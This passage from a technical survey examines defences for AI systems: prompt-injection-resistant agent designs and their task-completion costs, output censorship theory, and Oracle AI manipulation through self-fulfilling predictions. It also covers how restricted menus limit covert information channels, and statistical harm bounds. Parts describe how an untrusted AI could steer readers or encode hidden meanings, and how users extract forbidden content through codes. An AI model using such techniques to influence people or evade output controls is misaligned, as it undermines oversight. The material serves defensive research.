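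Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its optional security policies, which check whether data may go to a particular tool or recipient. CaMeL completes far fewer tasks with these policies on. Garby and colleagues found that on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, run three times each, it completed 32 to 34 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it completed 13 to 17 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them.

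Newer systems recover some of this loss. ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the Slack tasks with its policies on, partly because it can read data and then decide what to do next. RANDORI, Garby and colleagues' agent, completed 31 to 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks always on. It first runs its program on a simulated bank account, and its planning model can mark certain outside data as trusted in advance. Without that option, it completed 26 to 30 runs with the two models they tested. RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and with so few tasks the margins of error are about 20 points either way. Garby and colleagues didn't test an unrestricted agent, so their figures don't show the full loss.

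Restrictions can also reduce helpfulness without improving security. In tests for *INFUSE* (2026), Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% for three of four models. Neither Progent nor a simplified version of CaMeL clearly reduced the number of successful attacks.

AgentDojo probably makes fixed plans look better than they would in ordinary use. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and also contain legitimate instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Designs that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. An action-selector would do worse still, because its model can't read the request to log in.

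A person can approve some of the actions that a strict policy would block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares FIDES and its successor, PRUDENTIA, two systems that track where data came from and can ask for such approval. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks, against 75.7% for FIDES, but needed only about half as much human intervention. Fewer requests make the approvals more reliable, since people who have to confirm too many actions tend to stop reading the requests.

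## Pre-approved outputs against misuse and manipulation

The agent designs in the previous section mostly protect an honest user from text an attacker has planted in her data. Two other proposals limit the model to a short list of permitted answers. One guards against a user who may want help with something dangerous, and the other against the AI itself, which may choose its answers to influence the people who read them.

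### Permissible strings

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses "censorship" for any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs. The provider chooses a set $P$ of permissible strings from all the strings the model's tokens can form. A censorship mechanism passes on any string in $P$ unchanged and replaces every other string with a permissible one, such as "I am unable to answer".

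Filters and approved menus both fit this definition, but they differ in how the provider defines $P$. A semantic rule restricts what a text means, for example by forbidding explanations of how to commit a crime, while a syntactic rule restricts the text itself, for example by forbidding any word from a list of slurs. Requiring a text to be on the approved menu is a very strict syntactic rule.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

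Glukhov and colleagues first consider chatbots that write computer programs. A provider might want to block programs that do damage when run, so its filter would have to work out from a program's text what the program does. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can do this for every program. The theorem applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

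Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "ineligible". For any program $Q$, we can write a new program that runs $Q$ with its output hidden, then prints "ineligible". The new program prints the word only if $Q$ finishes, so the checker could always tell whether $Q$ finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

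Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, adds that the programs nobody can verify may be rare cases that attackers cannot reliably find or use.

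The theorem also allows a checker that errs on the side of blocking, like the Scala compiler that Odersky and colleagues use for agents. Nobody has a comparable checker for ordinary prose.

### Everything or nothing

A second argument applies to text of any length. It starts from the requirement that any filter that judges meaning must treat a coded version of an impermissible text as impermissible too if the recipient can decode it. This seems reasonable, since translating dangerous instructions into French doesn't make them safe to send to someone who reads French.

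The argument also assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user knows. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the provider must then permit either all strings or none.

Suppose only four texts exist, and the provider permits A, B and C but forbids D. There is a code in which A stands for D. The filter can't detect whether the user will read A as D, so it must treat A as impermissible. The same goes for B and C, so the provider can't forbid D without forbidding everything. The full proof extends this to longer lists by pairing permitted strings with an equal number of forbidden ones.

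The argument depends on the step from "the user may know such a code" to "the filter must block the text". Any text has a dangerous meaning under some code, so a filter that followed this rule would have to block everything. A provider that accepts a small risk of hidden meanings can still block some texts and permit others. If the helpline sends "Your report is due on Friday", the message almost certainly means what it appears to mean. The theorem rules out a guarantee against a determined user of a capable model, but it doesn't establish what share of harmful text a filter would catch in practice.

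Glukhov and colleagues give several caveats. Models sometimes make mistakes when they transform text, although this matters less now than it did in 2023. Users seldom know in advance which texts the provider permits, so they can't easily design a code that produces only those texts. The theorem covers only filters that check the output alone. A filter that also checks the user's message might detect the code, but it would then have to interpret the message's meaning. Finally, they say that they study the worst case, and that it is unclear whether people who work on AI safety want guarantees or would settle for good test results.

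*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, proving under cryptographic assumptions that efficient output filters cannot always distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

### Prompt templates and lookup tables

A list of pre-approved replies avoids the everything-or-nothing theorem because the system doesn't judge what a reply means. A coded version of an approved reply is normally not on the list, so the system blocks it. However, the provider can't claim that an approved reply will never carry a hidden meaning.

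Glukhov and colleagues instead propose a set of prompt templates with slots, which they call variables. For an email assistant that summarises incoming messages, one template is roughly "[Sender] assigns [Task] with a deadline of [Date]". A language model classifies the email and picks the template. The variables' contents are stored separately, where other software can use them without showing them to a language model. The dual LLM design for agents handles outside data similarly.

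A provider could write the templates by grouping similar past conversations and taking a typical example from each group, much as Google did for Smart Reply. Reviewers would then check and edit every template. If the output goes to another program, they can also test what each template makes that program do.

Glukhov and colleagues write that this check works whatever the variables contain, which is true for a program that reads only the template. But a person reads the completed sentence, so "[Sender] assigns [Task]" is safe only if the task is safe. For example, an employee could read that her manager has assigned her to pay a fraudster's invoice.

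The templates also leave out much of what users want to know. In one of them, the sender "shares project progress, including accomplishments, challenges, and next steps". A manager who reads this learns that the project has challenges, but not what they are.

The provider can also restrict the inputs. If users can make only listed requests, and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, the provider can generate and check all the answers in advance, then replace the model with a lookup table. Users can't trick the model because it is no longer running. On the helpline, a table with 20 requests would be a page of 20 frequently asked questions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a lookup table would be far less useful than a language model.

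Even a lookup table is hard to check if its answers depend on earlier requests, because the number of sequences to review grows exponentially with the number of requests, as it did for Tessa.

Reviewing replies for misuse is easier in one respect than reviewing Tessa's replies was, because the reviewer has to imagine only the most dangerous person who might read each reply. Tessa's reviewers would have had to imagine every situation in which a user might receive it. Nearly every reply on a benefits menu passes a review for misuse, because information such as a filing deadline is of little use to a criminal.

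### When the AI is not trusted

An Oracle AI can act only by answering questions. It can't move money or run a laboratory, but its answers influence people who can. A capable Oracle might persuade its readers to give it more power. It might also make its predictions come true by affecting what people do.

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the low-bandwidth Oracle, which must choose its answer from a fairly short list. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask this Oracle or a related design. He argues that the short list of possible answers restricts manipulation.

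If people write the list, the Oracle can't add an argument or a flattering phrase. Manipulative answers are presumably rare, too. If one possible answer in a million would manipulate the reader, a list of 1,024 answers chosen without regard to the Oracle's aims has only about a 0.1% chance of containing one, whereas an Oracle that writes freely can search for one. This calculation doesn't apply if the Oracle helped write the list. An agency with a small budget might well ask a language model to draft its list, and would then rely entirely on its reviewers to notice anything manipulative.

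An Oracle that picks answers from a list to earn a reward faces a bandit problem, with the answers as arms. It learns to pick whichever answer earns the most, even if it earns that reward by changing the outcome. Suppose a funder asks which of 20 research teams will achieve the most next year, then gives all its money to the team the Oracle picks. The funding makes almost any answer likely to come true, so the reward barely favors picking the best team. Restricting the Oracle to a short list doesn't prevent this, because every answer on the list is a self-fulfilling prediction.

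A prediction can also do harm without coming true. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor judged only on accuracy does best by answering exactly 70%. These patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, so the prediction is off by only 20 points. Any higher prediction triggers the extra care and is off by more than 50 points.

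Shortening the list further doesn't solve this. Suppose the predictor can answer only 20% or 90%, and its penalty is the squared difference between its answer and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

| Prediction | Extra care | Actual risk of death | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, if the list includes it | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

When only the last two answers are available, the predictor picks 20%, and most of these patients die, although most would have survived with extra care.

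### Which questions the Oracle cannot answer

Armstrong accepts that making the Oracle safer this way means people can't ask it whatever they like or have long discussions with it to clarify terms. Somebody has to list the possible answers in advance. The Oracle can therefore choose among 20 proposed treatments for a disease, but it can't propose another one or explain its choice.

Someone also has to score the answer before the episode ends. An episode is a single run in which the Oracle answers a question and receives its reward. Armstrong wants the Oracle to care only about the current episode, so that it has no reason to give a worse answer now to influence something later. He also rules out asking it another question before the episode ends.

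Some forbidden questions have indirect versions that are allowed. Armstrong suggests choosing among a million research projects by asking the Oracle to name one team to fund and picking another at random. After a year, the funder compares the two teams and rewards the Oracle if, in the funder's judgement, the named team did better. If both teams get the same funding, the Oracle can't earn the reward just by directing money to its choice. But the reward still depends on the funder's judgement, so the Oracle may favour teams that are good at impressing funders. And if each test takes a year, the Oracle answers only one question a year.

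Hudson addresses the incentive to manipulate rather than the list of approved outputs. The hospital asks at least two predictors for the risk of death with and without extra care. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. A predictor might still steer the hospital towards the more predictable treatment, but this would raise its rivals' accuracy as much as its own, so its score would not improve. Hudson proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its answer alone. With a suitable rule for combining the predictions, the hospital also chooses the best treatment in every equilibrium. The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment.

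### How much a choice can convey

The same calculation limits what an untrusted AI can tell its readers and what an untrusted user can extract from a chatbot. Someone who already knows all $N$ items on a menu learns only one thing from a reply, which is the item that the selector picked. Since $b$ bits can distinguish $2^b$ possibilities, a choice among $N$ items conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Over $k$ replies there are $N^k$ possible sequences, so the limit is

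$$\log_2 N^k=k\log_2 N.$$

A reply chosen from 1,024 pre-approved items conveys at most 10 bits, so 100 replies convey at most 1,000. That is 125 characters in a standard eight-bit encoding, or more if the text is compressed. A single 50-token reply in free text has $10^{250}$ possible forms, so it can convey about 830 bits.

| Items on the menu | Bits per reply | Bits over 100 replies | Replies that match one 50-token free-text reply |
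|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | about 830 |
| 21 (the helpline) | 4.4 | 439 | about 190 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,000 | about 83 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 1,993 | about 42 |

A reply from the menu conveys this much on average only if the reader considers every item equally likely. If the helpline sends its default reply half the time and splits the other half evenly among the other 20, a reply conveys 3.2 bits on average instead of 4.4.

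The count must include everything the untrusted party can vary. If the Oracle may refuse to answer, refusal counts as another item. The helpline's date-and-county template has 21,228 versions, so it conveys up to 14.4 bits if the model fills the slots. If a database fills them, the model can't use them to send a message. A slot for 20 characters of the model's own text would add up to 95 bits, even if the text were limited to letters and spaces.

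The bound implies that a reply from a menu of $N$ items can raise someone's chance of guessing a secret by at most a factor of $N$. If an attacker has a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing a password, a 10-bit reply, which is one of 1,024 items, can raise it to about one in a billion. Four such replies could be enough to reveal the password.

The bound doesn't cover the information already in the items. If one of two items were a complete guide to benefit fraud, a single reply could give the whole guide to a user who had never seen it, even though the choice between the items conveys only one bit. Reviewers have to read the items to catch such content.

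The number of bits also doesn't measure harm. In the hospital example, the choice between 20% and 90% conveys at most one bit but changes a patient's risk of death by 70 percentage points. A thousand bits about office opening hours would do no harm. An agency therefore can't convert a harm limit such as $\tau=0.05$ into a permitted number of bits.

### Permitted answers that add up

Glukhov and colleagues also warn that permitted answers can be combined into something impermissible. Checking each reply separately can't detect this, just as approving each of an agent's actions doesn't make every sequence of them safe. Keeping a record of all replies would help, but a provider can't always tell which conversations belong to the same person.

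They argue that, in the worst case, any menu with at least two items can eventually convey any message. This fits the arithmetic above, since two items can convey one bit per reply. However, the worst case requires a selector that has the dangerous information and chooses items according to the user's instructions. A small classifier that has learned only to match benefits questions with replies has no dangerous information to convey. An agency worried about misuse therefore has a reason to use a less capable selector, although a more capable one would probably reduce selection loss.

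The user may also need to know a lot already. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a chatbot able to output individual letters provides no information to a user who doesn't know what to spell with them.

A lookup table limits the total information its answers can convey. If each of $M$ permitted requests has one fixed answer from a menu of $N$, the choice of answers conveys at most $M\log_2 N$ bits, however often the user asks. With 20 requests and 1,024 possible answers, that is 200 bits. A system that accepts any message can keep conveying more information as the conversation continues. Limiting each user to ten replies would cap the total, but it would also cut off a claimant with a complicated case.

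### A leakage bound and its price

Counting bits treats all information alike. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, count only information that makes a malicious user more confident of something she shouldn't know. Suppose she initially gives the correct answer to a harmful question a probability of $p$, and after some replies she gives it $p'$. The leakage is

$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p}.$$

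If her confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only 0.03 bits. The formula gives the second increase less weight because she still has almost no confidence in the answer.

A defence satisfies a leakage bound $\varepsilon$ for $k$ exchanges if

$$\sup_{p\in\Phi,\;q_1,\dots,q_k}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a\in A}p(a\mid h)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(a)}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

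Here $A$ is the set of impermissible answers, $h$ is the record of the exchanges, and $\Phi$ is the set of initial beliefs the provider considers possible. The average is over the replies the system might give. The bound has to hold for the worst initial beliefs in $\Phi$ and the worst choice of $k$ questions, so the provider doesn't have to guess what a malicious user will ask. The provider must still decide which answers are impermissible and what such a user might already believe.

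Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each exchange leaks at most $\varepsilon$ bits, then $k$ exchanges leak at most $k\varepsilon$ bits plus a term for dependence between the replies. That term is zero if, for example, the model's replies are independent of each other given the user's initial beliefs. In that case, 100 replies that each leak at most 0.01 bits leak at most 1 bit in total.

A menu of $N$ responses automatically satisfies a bound of this kind, with $\varepsilon=\log_2 N$, if the user knows what is on it and updates her beliefs consistently. The choice of response conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits in total, so she can't learn more than that about harmful answers. But with 1,024 responses the bound is 10 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit. The same menu may therefore protect a long document but not a short fact.

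A tighter bound means giving up some useful replies. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, an earlier version of the paper, describe a simple defence that returns the model's real reply with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty string. If the worst question would leak $L$ bits on average without the defence, then

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\,1\right)$$

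keeps the leakage of each exchange within $\varepsilon$. With $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the user gets a real reply one time in four. If the safe reply is worthless to her, the system also loses three quarters of its helpfulness. Keeping the total leakage to 0.5 bits over 100 exchanges, with no dependence between them, would mean giving a real reply only one time in 400.

Restricting the model to pre-approved outputs limits honest users as much as malicious ones. The provider could apply the restriction only to risky questions, but recognising those questions would again require judging text by its meaning.

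The general theorem covers every defence that satisfies the bound. An honest user's benefit is how much she learns about her own question, and the theorem limits this to $\varepsilon$ plus two other amounts. The first is the uncertainty in her question that would remain even if she knew what the malicious user believes about the harmful question. The second is whatever the reply reveals in favour of harmless answers to the harmful question. The theorem therefore barely restricts help for a claimant who asks about a filing deadline, since her question has little to do with anything dangerous. It does restrict help for people who have a good reason to need the same information as a malicious user.

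Suppose someone asks the helpline whether a particular woman receives benefits, and at which office. Her lawyer may need to know, but an abusive former partner could use the answer to find her. Any wording that helps the lawyer also helps the former partner, so the helpline has to check who is asking. Glukhov and colleagues likewise recommend access controls, which assign levels of trust to users, tools and data. Restricted outputs such as templates would then be needed only where information passes between levels.

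## Free text with a statistical safety guarantee

A menu of pre-approved responses removes the risk of unreviewed text, but users who need a reply that nobody wrote can't get one. Two methods, one from 2025 and one from 2026, let the model write free text that nobody reviews in advance and put a statistical limit on its average harm. The 2025 method trains a model cautiously and tests it before release, while the 2026 method limits how far a new model can depart from one that already has a good record.

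### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model trained on example answers to follow instructions. People compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred reply higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. They penalise it for moving too far from the original model, because replies tend to get worse when training optimises only the score.

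The scores predict which reply people will prefer. If two replies score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous question is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. The method gives no assurance that the finished model meets this limit on new prompts, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds one.

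### Cautious training and a held-out test

Chittepu and colleagues split the available prompts into two parts. They train the model for helpfulness on the first part, while requiring the average harm score plus a margin to stay at or below the limit $\tau$. The margin is larger when the scores vary more. They add it because training adapts the model to these prompts, so its results on them are better than they would be on new prompts.

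The second part is for the safety test. The model replies to $m$ prompts that it didn't train on, and the harm model scores the replies. If the scores have average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the trained model passes if

$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large test with a permitted error rate $\delta$ of 10%. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developers may go back to the earlier model.

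Under the theorem, the chance of returning a model whose true average harm score exceeds $\tau$ is at most $\delta$. The theorem assumes the test average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. It also counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, so the guarantee doesn't cover whatever the developers use instead.

Suppose a model's harm score is −1 for nine replies in ten and +8 for the tenth, so its average is −0.1. With a limit of zero, the left side of the test is about +0.01 for 1,000 test prompts, so the model fails, and about −0.05 for 4,000 prompts, so it passes. The model passes the larger test only because the developers can be more certain of the average, and one reply in ten is still harmful.

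*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation", because very safe replies make up for unsafe ones, much as good replies add to the budget of a conservative bandit. It instead applies the constraint to each prompt-reply pair. Training towards that goal reduced the number of unsafe pairs from models that already met the average limit.

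The permitted error rate also applies only to a single attempt. If an agency kept training new models until one passed, with a fresh test set each time, there would be up to a 65% chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates would pass.

### What the test measures

The guarantee applies only to the learned harm score, which may differ from actual harm. If the people who compared replies didn't know that claimants must report a change of income, the harm model could give a low score to a reply that tells claimants not to report one. The chatbot could then pass the test even if its users lost their benefits. Dai and colleagues' harm model, which scored general safety and not compliance with benefits rules, agreed with human labels of safe and unsafe about 86% of the time.

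Even the zero on the scale is uncertain. Dai and colleagues also trained their harm model on safe and unsafe labels, so that zero marked the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues left out the labels and used only comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score would therefore leave every predicted preference unchanged, but it would turn an average of −1 into 4, and a model that had passed would fail.

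An agency could avoid both problems by having people rate the test replies. The same test works on human ratings, and rating 4,000 replies at two minutes each would take 133 hours. It would then bound average harm as the raters judged it, but raters would still miss harm that only becomes visible later.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave 100 new prompts to one of these, Llama 3.2 3B, and to a model trained with Dai and colleagues' method, and had GPT-4 compare the replies.

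| GPT-4's judgement | New method better | Tie | Older method better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The stricter training therefore had no visible cost in helpfulness. The difference in harmlessness is small enough to be chance.

To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times with the smallest model and a permitted error rate of 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. With no failures in 30 runs, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence (by the exact version of the rule of three), which is barely enough to confirm the claim. Because every candidate passed, the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

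Chittepu and colleagues also tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Both methods met the limits down to −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. They ran each setting once and measured success with the learned score.

### Limiting the departure from a trusted model

A safety test can only accept or reject a model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a model that would fail such a test. The method starts with a trusted policy, which is any existing way of choosing replies that keeps average harm within the limit. It might be a chatbot that has been in service for a year. The developers have also trained a new policy to be more helpful, but they don't know how harmful it is.

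For each possible reply, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the new policy gives it divided by the probability that the trusted policy gives it. A ratio of 40 means that the new policy is 40 times as likely to send that reply. The trusted policy's record says little about what happens when a system sends a reply that often, so the method caps the ratio at a number $\beta$. If $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ and $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ are the trusted and new probabilities of reply $a$ to message $x$, the clipped policy is

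$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)=\frac{\min\bigl(\pi_1(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr)}{\psi(x)},$$

where $\psi(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a claimant whose report is two weeks late texts the helpline, and only three replies are possible: "Call the office," "Send the late report," and "You don't need to do anything." Under the trusted policy, their probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Under the new policy, they are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, perhaps because users in training liked hearing that they didn't need to do anything. The expected harms of the three replies are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50.

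With $\beta=2$, the cap for "do nothing" is $2\times0.01=0.02$, so its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.02. The new probabilities of the other two replies are already below their caps, so they stay the same. The three numbers now add up to 0.62, and dividing each by 0.62 gives the third row of the table.

| $\beta$ | "Call the office" | "Send the late report" | "Do nothing" | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
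| 0.14 (same as trusted) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.028 |
| 1 | 25% | 72.5% | 2.5% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 16% | 81% | 3% | 0.044 |
| 4 | 16% | 78% | 6% | 0.058 |
| 40 (same as new) | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.217 |

With a harm limit of 0.05, the helpline could use $\beta=2$. Users would then get the right reply 81% of the time, compared with 29% under the trusted policy and 50% under the new one.

### Choosing β from past records

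The helpline doesn't know the harms in advance, so it has to estimate the last column from the trusted policy's records. Each record contains a message, the reply and the harm that followed. The helpline weights each record by the clipped policy's probability of sending that reply divided by the trusted policy's probability. For $\beta=2$, the weights are 0.23 for "call the office", 2.8 for "send the late report" and 3.2 for "do nothing". By averaging the weighted harms, the helpline can estimate the harm the clipped policy would do without sending any of its replies.

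To be cautious, the method adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight, $w_{\max}$, and the worst possible harm, here 1. If record $i$ has weight $w_i$ and harm $\ell_i$, a value of $\beta$ passes when

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\ell_i+w_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\;\le\;\tau.$$

The search starts with the most cautious value of $\beta$ and stops before the first one that fails. Suppose the helpline has 1,000 records like the example, with harms that match the true averages. The estimate is 0.047 at $\beta=2$ and 0.064 at $\beta=4$, so the helpline chooses 2 from the values in the table. With only 100 records, the imaginary record counts for more. The estimate is then 0.063 at $\beta=1$, which fails, so the helpline has to stay closer to the trusted policy.

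The direction of the search matters because harm need not rise steadily with $\beta$. A bold value may appear safe by luck, and picking the boldest value that appears safe would favour values whose harm has been underestimated. Prinster and colleagues' method instead stops at the first value that fails.

With free text, the helpline can't list every reply and calculate its clipped probability. It can use rejection sampling instead. The new model drafts a reply, and software computes how likely each model was to write it by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The software keeps the draft with probability

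$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)}\right)$$

and otherwise asks for another. In the example, it would always keep the first two replies and would discard "do nothing" 19 times out of 20. It would need 1.6 drafts per reply on average.

The software is more likely to reject long replies, because small differences between the models multiply with each token. If the new model gives each token 10% more probability than the trusted one does, the ratio for a 50-token reply is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. With $\beta=2$, the software would keep that draft less than 2% of the time, even if it was harmless and differed from the trusted model's replies only in style. The ratio measures how unusual a text is for the trusted model, and an unusual text may be a better answer.

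### The guarantee and its assumptions

With harm on a scale from 0 to 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\text{average harm}\;\le\;\tau+\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability term $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one record is replaced. If that change is 1%, a limit of 0.05 becomes a guarantee of about 0.06. If it is 10%, the guarantee weakens to 0.145. Stability therefore matters a great deal when the limit is strict. A helpline with few records of harm may lack this stability, since one extra harmful outcome could move the stopping point a long way.

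The theorem doesn't require a formula for harm or a measure of distance between texts. This is an advantage over the bandit methods, whose guarantees fail when the safety model is wrong. The developers also don't have to justify how they trained the new policy.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The trusted policy's average harm must be within the limit, and the records must show the harm that occurred. A helpline that never hears about lost benefits would calibrate $\beta$ on harm figures that are too low. Developers must be able to compute both models' probabilities, which they can't do if a supplier hides them. Messages must also keep coming from the same distribution. The theorem uses exact weights that take too long to compute in practice, so Prinster and colleagues' software approximates them.

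### A menu as the trusted policy

If the trusted policy is a strict menu of replies that people have checked, the clipped policy never sends anything off the menu, however large $\beta$ is. The menu gives every unlisted text a probability of zero, and $\beta$ times zero is zero. The clipped policy could still learn to choose better among the listed replies, which would reduce selection loss but not coverage loss.

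The theorem excludes this case because it requires shared support, meaning that every reply possible under one policy must be possible under the other. Prinster and colleagues suggest meeting this requirement by mixing a little of the trusted policy into the new one. That makes every menu item possible under the new policy, but the trusted policy still never sends unlisted text, so the requirement is still not met.

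The helpline would have to mix free text into the trusted policy, then show that the mixture is within the limit. Until it had evidence about free text, the helpline could send free text to only about 3% of users, the same share as for an untested reply under a limit on average harm. Those users would have no protection while the helpline collected its records.

A language model trained to imitate good replies avoids the problem because it assigns some probability to almost any text. But nobody has read everything it might write, so evidence of its safety has to come from experience with its replies.

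### Medical answers and designed sequences

Prinster and colleagues' medical experiment used a related method that filters claims instead of clipping a policy. The data were GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, which another model had split into separate claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rated its confidence in each claim and separately judged whether a reference answer supported it. The filter deletes every claim below a confidence cutoff. The aim is to limit the share of remaining claims that are false while keeping as many true ones as possible.

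Raising the cutoff can increase the share of false claims in an answer. Suppose an answer contains one false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and three true claims with a confidence of 0.5. A cutoff below 0.5 keeps all four claims, so a quarter of them are false, but a cutoff of 0.8 keeps only the false one. The older method this one builds on requires harm to fall steadily as the cutoff rises, so it can't handle such cases directly.

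Over 25 random splits of the data, the new filter kept the average share of false claims at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. It kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. However, an answer with no claims left counts as having no false ones, so the filter can meet its target by deleting every claim. Deleting a true claim can also make an answer more dangerous, for instance if the filter removes a warning about alcohol but keeps the dose.

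The sequence design experiment tested clipping directly. The task imitates protein design, in which many sequences can't be made in a laboratory. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and those containing a forbidden pair of adjacent symbols were infeasible. The trusted policy was a model trained on improvements found by an earlier search. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the model to propose higher-scoring sequences.

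Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Clipping kept it near the chosen limit, and scores still improved. Moderate control gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

But "moderate" here means limits above 0.6, so more than half the proposals could still be infeasible. That rate would waste some tests in a laboratory, but on a helpline it would mean harming most of the users. The computer could also check feasibility immediately and without error. The experiment shows that clipping can control a language model's output when someone can measure the harm, but harm from advice is difficult to measure.

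### Bounding unnecessary interference

Neither guarantee limits how much helpfulness the model loses. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often a safety method changes a reply that would have been safe anyway, which is one part of that loss. The paper's method uses a classifier to estimate, at each token, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. If that probability is below a cutoff $c$, the model has to pick a different token.

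With a perfect classifier, if a proportion $p$ of the model's replies to each prompt is safe, the method changes at most a fraction

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the safe ones. With $p=0.9$ and $c=0.3$, that is 4.8%. Real classifiers make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the cutoff by checking how often the method interferes with a separate set of safe replies.

In tests on three sets of prompts, the method raised the share of harmless replies from 76–86% to about 93%. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as competing methods, and sometimes better. Its clearest benefit was that it left most already safe replies unchanged, while other methods made them less helpful. This suggests that some of the helpfulness lost to safety controls is avoidable.

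Llama 3.1 8B both supplied the safety labels for training the classifier and evaluated the final results, so the test would miss any harm that this model doesn't detect. The bound also doesn't cover how many unsafe replies get through.

### An average over users

The guarantees from Chittepu and colleagues and from Prinster and colleagues both average over messages. A low average can therefore hide much greater harm to a small group, such as people in crisis, just as it can for refusals in emergencies.

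Prinster and colleagues say that their guarantee suits decisions about whether to deploy a system across a population, and is less informative about a particular action in a particular context. It also averages over the sets of records that the developers might have collected, so an unlucky set can lead them to choose a $\beta$ that is too risky, as long as other sets would have made up for it. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in this respect, because at least 90% of runs must stay within the limit when $\delta$ is 10%. But within each run, the limit still applies to an average over prompts.

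The helpline could calibrate separately for people in crisis if it could recognise them. But if they sent 2% of the messages, only 20 of 1,000 records would come from them. Even with no recorded harm and equal weights, the imaginary worst-case record would bring the estimate to $1/21$, or 0.048, which is barely under a limit of 0.05. Smaller groups make the guarantee more relevant to each person but harder to obtain, and it still applies to the group rather than to any one person.

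### When the messages change

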